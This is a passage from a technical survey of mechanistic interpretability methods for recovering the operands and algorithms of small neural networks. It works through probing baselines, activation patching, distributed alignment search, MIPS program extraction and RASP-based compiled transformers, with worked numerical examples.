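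Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean target. With squared error, the network again handled half the numbers and dropped the other half. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each number over five to seven neurons that were also used for other numbers.

Squared error is a common objective for models that output numbers, and Zhang and colleagues use it. Small numerical models may therefore compute in superposition less often than the toy models of storage would suggest, although a single artificial task is weak evidence. In large models, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things may indicate superposition, but a rotated basis or an accident of initialisation can produce the same behaviour. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of the three contributes in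 a trained model.

Some quantities are not represented along a single direction, even without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe circular representations of days and months, and a curved representation in a model that counts. A method that looks for single directions splits such a curve into pieces, and no one piece represents the count.

### Whether exact operands exist

Everything above assumes that operands exist, which some researchers doubt. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) discusses how to divide a network into mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and notes that they do not generally correspond to neurons, heads or layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has a single natural decomposition. On this view, different decompositions suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or understanding generalisation.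 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more hopeful that networks have natural divisions, but acknowledges that work so far has not produced a canonical set of units.

Even in the two-dimensional example, the module's operand may not be exactly a + b. If training leaves the module reading along (1, 0.45) instead of (1, 0.5), it receives a + 0.96b, which is 7.8 for a = 3 and b = 5. If a later step rounds to the nearest whole number, the model outputs 8, the same as a program that adds a and b. For a = 3 and b = 20, however, the model outputs 22 and the program outputs 23. The sum is therefore only approximately the module's operand, and only over some range of inputs. In a large network, the missing 0.04b might also matter to another computation.

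*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if the map from activations to variables may take any form. A claim about operands is therefore informative only if it restricts how they can be encoded, for example to linear directions, and that restriction is itself a guess about the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tries to reduce this guesswork by decomposing the weights instead of the activations, so that the components stay within the original architecture.

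These arguments count more against a unique, exact list of operands than against operands in general. In the original example, the weights keep the module's input at 8 when a rises by 1 and b falls by 1, and this holds in any basis. The short programs that Huang and colleagues extracted also suggest that some small transformers have operands close enough to exact for a program to match the models' predictions. For arithmetic in a large language model, it is still unclear how close to exact the operands need to be. A researcher who names an operand there should also state how large an error the claim allows and which inputs it covers.

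## Testing whether the model uses a quantity it represents

A probe can recover a quantity that no later step reads, so a researcher who has decoded a likely operand still has to find out whether the model uses it. Darade and Thorat did this for a small transformer that extracts digits. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Write down a candidate algorithm and the intermediate values it would compute.
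2. Fit linear probes for those values at each position and layer.
3. Fit the same probes to an untrained network, and try to predict the values from the raw inputs.
4. Block attention from the positions that produce the answer to the position where the probes succeed.
5. Patch that route with activations from inputs that differ in one factor only.
6. Search the whole model for a small set of routes that is enough to do the task.

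### The candidate algorithm

The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and returns the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For example, 345 is 531 in base 8, so the answer is 1 for D = 0, 3 for D = 1 and 5 for D = 2. A short formula gives the answer:

```
answer = floor(N / B^D) mod B

N = 345, B = 8, D = 1:   345 / 8 = 43.125   →   43   →   43 mod 8 = 3
```

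The candidate intermediates are B^D, the quotient N / B^D and the quotient rounded down. Listing them in advance makes the hypothesis testable, but the list doesn't cover every way of doing the task. With B = 8 and D = 2, for example, a model could divide by B and round down twice, taking 345 to 43 and then to 5, without computing B^D.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random seeds, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, and tested them on pairs of number and base that were not in the training data. Average accuracy was 99.83%, and two of the three models made no mistakes. The models therefore do more than recall training examples, but this doesn't show that their method would work for larger numbers.

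### Probes and their baselines

The test inputs list N, then B, then D, so with a causal mask the digit of D is the first position where the model could combine all three. The probes for the intermediates worked best at that position. In the table, R² is the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts on examples it was not fitted to, and layers are numbered from 0.

| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | R² from activations | R² from raw N, B and D |
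|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / B^D rounded down | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results fit the formula well, since the intermediates appear early and the answer appears late. The last column shows that simple correlations with the inputs explain only part of the probes' success. But a linear function of three numbers is a weak baseline, because the model gives each digit token its own vector, so a linear probe can already fit a separate value for each digit.

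In a harder test, Darade and Thorat rebuilt each model with its initial random weights and found that probes could decode much of the same information, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score for B^D at layer 0, but never more than about a third of the gap for the quotients. An R² of 0.96 for a quotient is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to compute it.

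*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this comparison should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. Similarly, the 2025 paper reports that a probe could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights. It also suggests re-randomising only one block of a trained model, or using a partly trained one, to narrow down where the information comes from.

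A probe may also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes fitting the same kind of probe to random labels, and calls the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 20 points. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

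Random labels can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. But random labels would not have exposed the problem with the quotients, because the quotients are decodable from the untrained network, so a probe on it could also be highly selective.

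### Blocking and patching one route

Darade and Thorat next blocked attention from the two output positions to the D position in only some layers and left everything else unchanged.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The model clearly depends on this route, most of all in layer 1. Attention in layer 1 reads what layer 0 wrote at the D position, but the quotients are easiest to decode after layer 2. This is some evidence against the formula, but it isn't decisive, because the quotients can already be decoded earlier. Blocking a route can show that the model depends on it, but not which quantity it carries.

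A small drop in accuracy after blocking a route is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The model still gets 91% of the answers right with layers 2 to 9 blocked, and 73% with layers 0 and 1 blocked, so each group of layers can partly replace the other.

Patching can show what the route carries. Darade and Thorat ran the model on one input but had the output positions read the D position's keys and values from another input, the donor. They first patched only layer 1, using donors that differed only in D. The model gave the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and its original answer in 25.11%. They then patched every layer, using donors that differed in only one of N, B and D.

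Suppose the original input is N = 345, B = 8 and D = 1, and the answer is 3. If the route carries the rounded quotient, and the output positions reduce it modulo the original base, the answer should change with all three kinds of donor. If the route carries only D, the answer should change only when D changes. The last column gives the measured results over all test inputs of each kind.

| Donor (N, B, D) | Donor's rounded quotient | Answer if the route carries the quotient | Answer if it carries only D | Measured result |
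|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 8, 1 | 45 | 5 | 3 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| 345, 10, 1 | 34 | 2 | 3 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| 345, 8, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

Patching only with donors that differ in D would have been misleading, because both hypotheses predict the same answer for those donors. Donors that differ in N rule out the quotients, and donors that differ in B also rule out B^D. Although all three intermediates can be decoded at the D position, the value of D is the only information affecting the answer that the output positions get from this route.

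This result covers only one route, and Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the output positions compute a quotient themselves after receiving N, B and D separately. They suggest that the quotients may appear at the D position because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Weights that help the output positions combine the inputs could produce similar quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

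### Searching for a sufficient circuit

The model might also combine the three inputs at some other position before the output. To check, Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, blocking each incoming attention route in turn. They kept a route if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, then repeated the test at the positions where the kept routes began.

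The resulting circuits kept about 28% of the possible connections between positions and reached 93.40% accuracy on test inputs. The circuits from the three seeds were almost identical, with 17 of 18 connections in common. N, B and D mostly reached the output positions by separate routes and were combined only there. When Darade and Thorat varied the thresholds, they found no stable connection that combined N, B and D before the output positions.

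The search shows that these routes are enough for most answers, but not that they form the only or smallest such circuit. The missing six points of accuracy mean that some discarded routes also contribute. The experiment identifies the operands that reach the output, but it doesn't yield a program because it doesn't explain how the output positions turn N, B and D into a digit.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

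Darade and Thorat could patch a whole route because they knew which positions to connect. But if an operand shares a vector with other quantities, replacing the whole vector changes those quantities too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to search for the part of the vector that holds one variable.

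The basic test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm supplies the expected result. The researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on a base input, replaces one variable's value in each with its value from a source input, and checks whether the outputs agree.

One of their examples is a small network that returns "true" when two inputs are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and checks whether the sum of the results exceeds 1.8:

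```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2        true if h1 + h2 > 1.8

base   (0, 1):   h = (−0.34, 0.94)
source (1, 1):   h = ( 0.60, 1.28)
```

Replacing the first input of the base with that of the source gives (1, 1), so the algorithm returns "true". But replacing h1 in the network with its value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network returns "false". The replacement fails because h1 depends on both inputs. Rotating h back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2. If we replace x1 with its value from the source and rotate forward again, we get (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network returns "true".

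Distributed alignment search learns the rotation when it isn't known in advance. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which swapping a chosen number of coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The original method needs a separate run for each number of coordinates, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns this number.

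Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a task where a network sees two pairs of random vectors and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. Swapping the two equality checks in the first layer of a 16-neuron network gave 100% accuracy, whereas the best search over groups of neurons gave 60%, with chance at about 50%. They then searched within the subspace for the left-hand check and could not find the identity of the first object, which suggests that this subspace holds the result of the comparison and not the objects.

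The same follow-up gave the opposite result for a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The method found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", with 100% accuracy. However, Geiger and colleagues could split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word. A program that took the relation as its operand would therefore have compared the words too early. High accuracy for a variable doesn't rule out that it is really two separate operands.

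Méloux and colleagues call this kind of approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables. It can only find variables that someone has proposed. The accuracy depends on which inputs the researcher swaps. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish that the match is exact.

### The objection to unrestricted maps

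A rotation is only one possible map from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network under a few assumptions, mainly that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that, for any given output, each layer has an activation that produces it. The map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and turn each swap into an activation that gives the required output.

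The paper also shows that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In the task with two pairs, rotations worked much worse in the third layer, but non-linear maps were close to perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. In language models with random weights, they reached 100% on the task of identifying who received something in a sentence with two names. These models could not do the task at all, so the maps must have supplied the computation.

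In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They accept that a network implements every algorithm for which a map exists, but deny that every such claim explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs outside the sample used to find the map. The non-linear map for the two-name task fails this test because its accuracy was low on sentences with new names. Yet the 100% scores came from held-out sentences, so holding out examples of the same kind is too weak a check.

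Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The same experiments give this some support, because the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with a language model's ability during training, while a complex map was near-perfect from the start. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that rotations, which are linear, could not impose the algorithm on small random networks, but began to succeed when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. However, some networks represent quantities non-linearly, and a linear search could miss those quantities.

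Linear maps can also give false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a map can join a direction that merely separates the inputs to another that controls the output. Suppose a vector holds a carry flag c that no later step reads, along with the finished tens digit t of a sum:

```
h = (c, t)         z = (c, t − c)

27 + 64 = 91:      h = (1, 9)      z = (1, 8)
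18 + 11 = 29:      h = (0, 2)      z = (0, 2)

first entry of z from the second sum:   z = (0, 8)   →   h = (0, 8)   →   81
```

The change from h to z is linear and invertible. An algorithm with a carry gives 81 when the carry changes from 1 to 0. The swap succeeds for every pair of sums, but only because the map adds the flag back into t. Copying only c in the original vector would leave the answer at 91.

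Sutter and colleagues found something similar in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They could not locate a carry using rotations alone. Adding a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates made the swaps work, but removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They conclude that the subspace can control the answer without being necessary for addition. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts and this one may still represent the carry non-linearly.

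Researchers dispute how serious such cases are. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a swap works by activating a direction that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it uses directions with no effect of their own. Sutter and colleagues answered that in their cases the two directions are causally unrelated, which is a stronger reason for doubt. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can produce false positives.

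Darade and Thorat avoid this problem by patching a whole route, which copies everything the output positions read from the D position without fitting a map. However, this method cannot separate two operands carried by the same route. Researchers who need a learned map to separate them can at least remove the subspace they find, repeat the search on a random network, and test the swaps on a different kind of input.

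## Recovering integers and bits from hidden states

Probes and interchange interventions test variables that a researcher has already proposed. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues published MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that looks for the variables automatically and turns a trained network into Python code. It works on recurrent networks, and Zhang and colleagues later used its results as the baseline for their transformer.

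### Why a recurrent network is easier

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

```
h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))        y(t) = g(h(t))
```

In MIPS, f and g are MLPs with the same weights at every step. Any information about earlier inputs that later steps need has to be in the hidden state h, so we know where the operands are. A transformer, however, can store the same number at several positions and layers, or read the original tokens again.

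*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compares recurrent networks and transformers on a counting task. The model sees up to 20 tokens and then a trigger, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The recurrent networks kept a single count, which went up before the trigger and down after it. Two-layer transformers without position codes had no running count to find, because they recomputed the total at each step, counting +1 for each token before the trigger and −1 for each response.

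MIPS also assumes that the hidden state takes a limited set of distinct values. The network is then a finite state machine, which can be described by a table giving the next state for every state and input. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed such a machine forming as they trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to report whether a sequence of up to ten bits contained an odd number of ones. The network began with only a few states and developed a separate one for every training sequence. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the network then worked on sequences of up to 10,000 bits. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, both states led to the same future outputs. They argue that states merge because, when one state already leads to the right output, moving a nearby state towards it is sometimes the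 fastest way to reduce the error.

Researchers have extracted finite-state machines by clustering hidden states since the early 1990s, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). But the list of clusters can be very long. For example, a running sum has a different state for every total, although the same addition rule describes every update. MIPS therefore splits each state into a few integers or bits and looks for formulas that update them.

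### A small network in a standard form

The first step is to find the smallest network that learns the task. Michaud and colleagues searched about 75 million combinations of hidden-state size and MLP width and depth, giving priority to fewer layers, then a smaller hidden state, then narrower layers. They trained five networks for each combination they tried, and accepted it if at least one got every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples. The resulting sizes often made sense. For example, the smallest network that could output the number from k steps earlier had k + 1 hidden entries, enough to store the current number and the k before it.

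The weights of these networks still look random because the hidden state, like the residual stream, has no fixed basis. If f is linear, any invertible matrix A turns the network into an equivalent one as follows, with vectors written as columns:

```
h(t) = W·h(t−1) + V·x(t) + b        y(t) = G(U·h(t) + c)

W′ = A·W·A⁻¹      V′ = A·V      b′ = A·b      U′ = U·A⁻¹
```

MIPS applies five "normalisers" in a fixed order to choose a simple version:

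| Normaliser | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whitening | Rescales the hidden state to vary equally in every direction, which makes the next calculation more stable |
| Jordan normal form | Makes W as close to diagonal as possible, so that the hidden entries interact as little as possible |
| Toeplitz | Simplifies V while leaving W unchanged |
| De-bias | Moves constants that W would discard at the next step out of b and into the output network |
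| Quantisation | Rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number |

Suppose a network for the neighbour sum stores the current number c and the previous number p as the vector (0.5c + 2p, 2c). For c = 2 and p = 7, this is (15, 4). At each step, W moves the second entry into the first and V adds (0.5, 2) times the new input:

```
W = | 0  1 |      V = | 0.5 |      A = | 0.5  −0.125 |
    | 0  0 |          |  2  |          |  0     0.5  |

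A·W·A⁻¹ = W       A·V = (0, 1)     A·(15, 4) = (7, 2)
```

W cannot be made diagonal, but it is already in Jordan normal form, which also allows ones just above the diagonal. The Toeplitz normaliser then determines A, which transforms the hidden state into the previous and current numbers.

Training never produces such a clean W. If the zero in the bottom left corner were 0.0001, W would be diagonalisable, but the change of basis would have entries as large as 50. MIPS avoids this by treating quite large deviations as zero. Also, the Jordan form describes the update exactly only when f is linear. For other networks, MIPS calculates W as if there were no ReLUs, so the result is only a rough guide to a good basis.

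### Finding the lattice

Hidden states that encode integers lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted, so their values may still not be whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues recover the integers with what they call an integer autoencoder, which compresses each state h into a list of integers k from which h can be rebuilt as A·k + b.

In one dimension, the method looks for the largest number that divides all the gaps between points. Suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so the spacing is 1.5:

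```
1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2
```

The states therefore stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The lack of a 3 in the data doesn't matter here, but if only 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7 had occurred, the spacing would have appeared to be 3.

Noise is a bigger problem. If the states were 1.71, 3.19, 6.20 and 7.70, the gaps would be 1.48, 3.01 and 1.50, and their greatest common divisor would be 0.01. MIPS therefore treats small remainders as zero. It tries many tolerances and keeps the one that gives the shortest description, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining error.

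With two integers, the method uses areas instead of gaps. Any two vectors between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a multiple of the smallest cell's area. MIPS finds the greatest common divisor of these areas, then combines the vectors until two of them span a cell of that size. If f is linear, MIPS can instead read the basis vectors from the weights, as V, W·V and so on. In the neighbour-sum example these are (0.5, 2) and (2, 0), and 2·(0.5, 2) + 7·(2, 0) = (15, 4).

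These basis vectors are not the only possible ones. The vectors (2.5, 2) and (2, 0) generate exactly the same points:

```
(15, 4) = 2·(0.5, 2) + 7·(2, 0)        variables: c and p
        = 2·(2.5, 2) + 5·(2, 0)        variables: c and p − c
```

Two bases generate the same lattice if an integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 converts one into the other. The inverse of such a matrix also contains only integers, so we can convert the variables in both directions without fractions. Doubling one basis vector would double the area of the cell and miss half the points. The lattice rules out most changes of basis, but we cannot determine from it whether the second variable is p or p − c. MIPS favors short basis vectors for simplicity, so its choice is not evidence about which variable the network uses.

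The starting point and the sign are also arbitrary. For example, the recovered program for a running sum starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

### The binary adder

When the hidden states form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, MIPS can treat them as 1, 2 or 3 bits and try every way of labelling the clusters. Both f and g then become tables of integers or bits, and the last step is to find formulas for them. For bits, one candidate formula lists the rows that give 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, another candidate uses only their sum. MIPS keeps the shortest correct formula. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from a few operations, such as addition, multiplication, absolute value and remainder.

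The network for adding two binary numbers had four clusters, which MIPS turned into two bits. This is the program it produced, condensed and with the variables renamed:

```
digit, carry = 0, 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit, carry = carry ^ c ^ d, carry + c + d > 1
    print(digit)
```

The symbol ^ stands for XOR. The input lists start with the lowest bit, so 3 + 6 runs as follows:

| Bit of 3 | Bit of 6 | Carry in | Digit | Carry out |
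|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The binary digits 1, 0, 0, 1 stand for 9. The program uses the standard method of adding column by column, and Michaud and colleagues also proved it correct with a proof checker. MIPS found the carry without anyone suggesting that the network might use one.

### The sum of the last five numbers

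The effect of the normalisers is clearest for a network that adds the last five numbers. Without them, MIPS produced this program, again condensed:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = (c - b + 190,
                     b - c - d - e + x + 480,
                     b - e + 8,
                     e - b - x + 472,
                     a + b - e - 187)
    print(483 - d)
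```

With the normalisers, it produced this one:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    print(a + b + c + d + e)
```

In Liao's (2024) *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the Jordan form normaliser simplified the updates, the Toeplitz and de-bias normalisers reduced the number of places where x appears and the number of terms in the output, and the quantisation normaliser made all the variables integers.

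Both programs are correct. If x₀ is the current number and x₁ to x₄ are the four before it, the variables of the longer program hold:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| a | 198 − x₁ − x₂ |
| b | −11 + x₀ + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ |
| c | −3 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ |
| d | 483 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ |
| e | x₁ + x₄ |

Apart from the constants, an integer matrix with determinant 1 converts the last five numbers into these variables. The two programs therefore store the same information in different bases. But the longer one keeps the total in d, while the shorter one adds five numbers at the output, so someone who read only one of them could easily be wrong about where the network does the addition.

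Grant and colleagues say that MIPS produces a program sufficient for the network's behaviour but does not relate that program to the network's internal mechanism. The second claim seems too strong, because the lattice maps each hidden state to values of the program's variables. However, Michaud and colleagues judged success only by the program's accuracy on the task. Interchange interventions on the hidden state would be a stricter test.

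### Results and failures

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It was also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts but saw only one short example of each task, while the networks trained on thousands of examples at a time.

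The 62 tasks also exclude any that the networks had failed to learn perfectly, so the results measure extraction only after successful training. Michaud and colleagues list which formula finder each task called for, and the success rates differ greatly:

| Formula finder | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| General search over integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
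| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 linear successes come from two task families: summing the last few numbers and recalling an earlier number. MIPS recovered binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

MIPS sometimes fails because the hidden states are too noisy or distorted to fit a lattice well. On the task of computing the difference between the absolute values of two neighbouring numbers, it produced a table with a few wrong integers. A person could guess the rule from the table, but the search accepts only formulas that fit the examples exactly. Michaud and colleagues report that many tasks only just failed, and suggest training on a smaller range of numbers.

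The other cause is that some networks compute with continuous variables. Michaud and colleagues give this as the reason for the failures on the task of finding the most frequent number in a list. A network could, for example, keep a score for each number and compare the scores at the end. If the scores change by uneven amounts, the hidden states do not form a lattice, so there are no integers to recover from them.

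The formula search may explain some other failures. MIPS did not recover the running maximum or minimum, and its list of operations includes neither.

### Work since MIPS

Later researchers have made extraction easier by changing the network. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes a recurrent network's design and training to make its states easier to cluster. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for transformers. Their results were close to those of MIPS on most of the integer tasks that both attempted, and they added five tasks with continuous values. Huang and colleagues instead extracted programs from transformers with ordinary training.

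Continuous variables in ordinary recurrent networks remain difficult. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of small models as a challenge to other researchers. Some of the models in ARC's *AlgZoo* are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list of real numbers. One has 16 hidden neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. After rescaling, two of its neurons approximately follow these rules:

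```
n2(t) = ReLU(n2(t−1) + n4(t−1))
n4(t) = ReLU(x(t) − n2(t−1) − n4(t−1))
```

On the input 4, 7, 2, starting from zero, they give:

| Input | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The sum of the two neurons is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). ARC found this by reading the weights, which works even though the values do not lie on a lattice. It identified similar maxima in three more neurons, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to read this way.

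The largest of these models that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's demanding standard requires an explanation to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights. ARC then adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts the explanation relies on are and how surprising the true accuracy remains given the explanation. It considers the model fully understood only if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes such maxima with 99% accuracy. However, it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, so the handmade network does not explain how the trained one solves the task.

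## Transformers built with labelled variables

A designer can fix a transformer's operands before training. If every variable has its own entries in the residual stream, and every head and MLP reads whole variables, the weights show where each operand is, how the vector encodes it, and which steps read it. Tracr and Transformer Programs, both from 2023, work this way. Tracr compiles a human-written program into weights. Transformer Programs learn their weights from data, and a script then converts the trained models to Python. Both are based on the language RASP, and Huang and colleagues use a modified version of it for their extracted programs.

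### RASP

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021. A RASP program works on whole sequences, starting from `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, counted from 0). An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does. For each position, `select` marks the positions to read from, and `aggregate` averages the values there. Together, they correspond roughly to an attention head.

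The following program counts how often the letter x has appeared so far. Its first three lines are the main example in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023).

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
count      = frac_prevs * (indices + 1)
```

| Position | Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
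| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/2 | 2 |

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into a transformer, the reverse of extraction. It works out which operations depend on which and what values each variable can take. It then translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. Each variable has its own subspace throughout the network, orthogonal to all the others. A numerical variable has one entry, which holds its magnitude. A categorical variable has a one-hot code, with one entry for each possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest.

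The first three lines above compile to a model whose residual stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input embedding, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

RASP also has an instruction that counts the selected positions. Attention can only average, so Tracr implements the count with an attention head and an MLP. The head attends equally to the w selected positions and the start marker. Its value is 1 at the marker and 0 at the selected positions, so it outputs 1/(1 + w), which the MLP converts to w. With three selected positions, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP returns 4 − 1 = 3.

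Researchers also use compiled models to test interpretability methods, since the program is known. Sun and Toneva mention a collection of 121 RASP programs generated by GPT-4. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes compilers for a language that can express any computation, although they target a modified transformer with only discrete attention.

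Giving every variable its own subspace requires a large residual stream. Lindner and colleagues therefore added a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer entries. They trained only this matrix, to reproduce both the model's output and the vector after each layer. The x-counting model needed only 6 entries instead of 14 to work about as well as before. In a version with 8 entries, the matrix did not preserve the letters a, b and c, which are irrelevant to the task. It kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly separate and stored the positions in overlapping directions, as expected from the earlier toy models of superposition.

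A second model, which sorts distinct numbers, remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled model stored each number's target position as a one-hot code, whereas the compressed model appeared to store it as a magnitude. Training had changed the encoding even though the objective penalised such changes, so Tracr's label for it was no longer correct. A method that learns from data and keeps its labels correct has to restrict what training can change.

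### Learning a program from data

Friedman and colleagues impose such restrictions in their Transformer Programs. Each head or MLP appends its output to the residual stream as a new variable instead of adding it to existing entries. If every variable is categorical with k possible values, the residual stream of a model with L layers of H heads ends with (2 + L·H)·k entries, where the 2 counts the token and position variables.

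Each head has three gates, which choose the variables it uses as query, key and value. A gate is a one-hot vector with one entry per variable, so it selects exactly one. The head also has a predicate matrix of zeros and ones, with k rows and k columns. Each row contains a single 1, which specifies the key value that matches a given query value:

```
S = (x·W_Q) · W_predicate · (x·W_K)ᵀ

S(t,s) = 1 if the key at s matches the query at t, otherwise 0
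```

The head uses hard attention, copying the value from the nearest match, or from the start marker if there is none.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads alternating letters and numbers. When a letter appears again, the model should output the number that followed it before. It has two layers with one head each, and k is 10, so the final vector has 40 entries. On the input a, 1, b, 2, a, the correct answer is 1:

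| Position | Token | Output of the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start |
| 2 | 1 | a |
| 3 | b | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | b |
| 5 | a | 2 |

The first head uses positions as query and key, and copies the previous token. The second uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 5, the query is a, which matches the key at position 2, so the second head copies the 1 from there. The trained model made no mistakes on held-out inputs.

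There are about 2 × 10²² ways to set the gates and predicates of even this small model, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent can't search them directly either, because a choice between options doesn't change smoothly. Friedman and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces each choice with a weighted mixture during training. The model learns a score z for each option, adds random noise g, and divides by a temperature τ before applying a softmax:

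```
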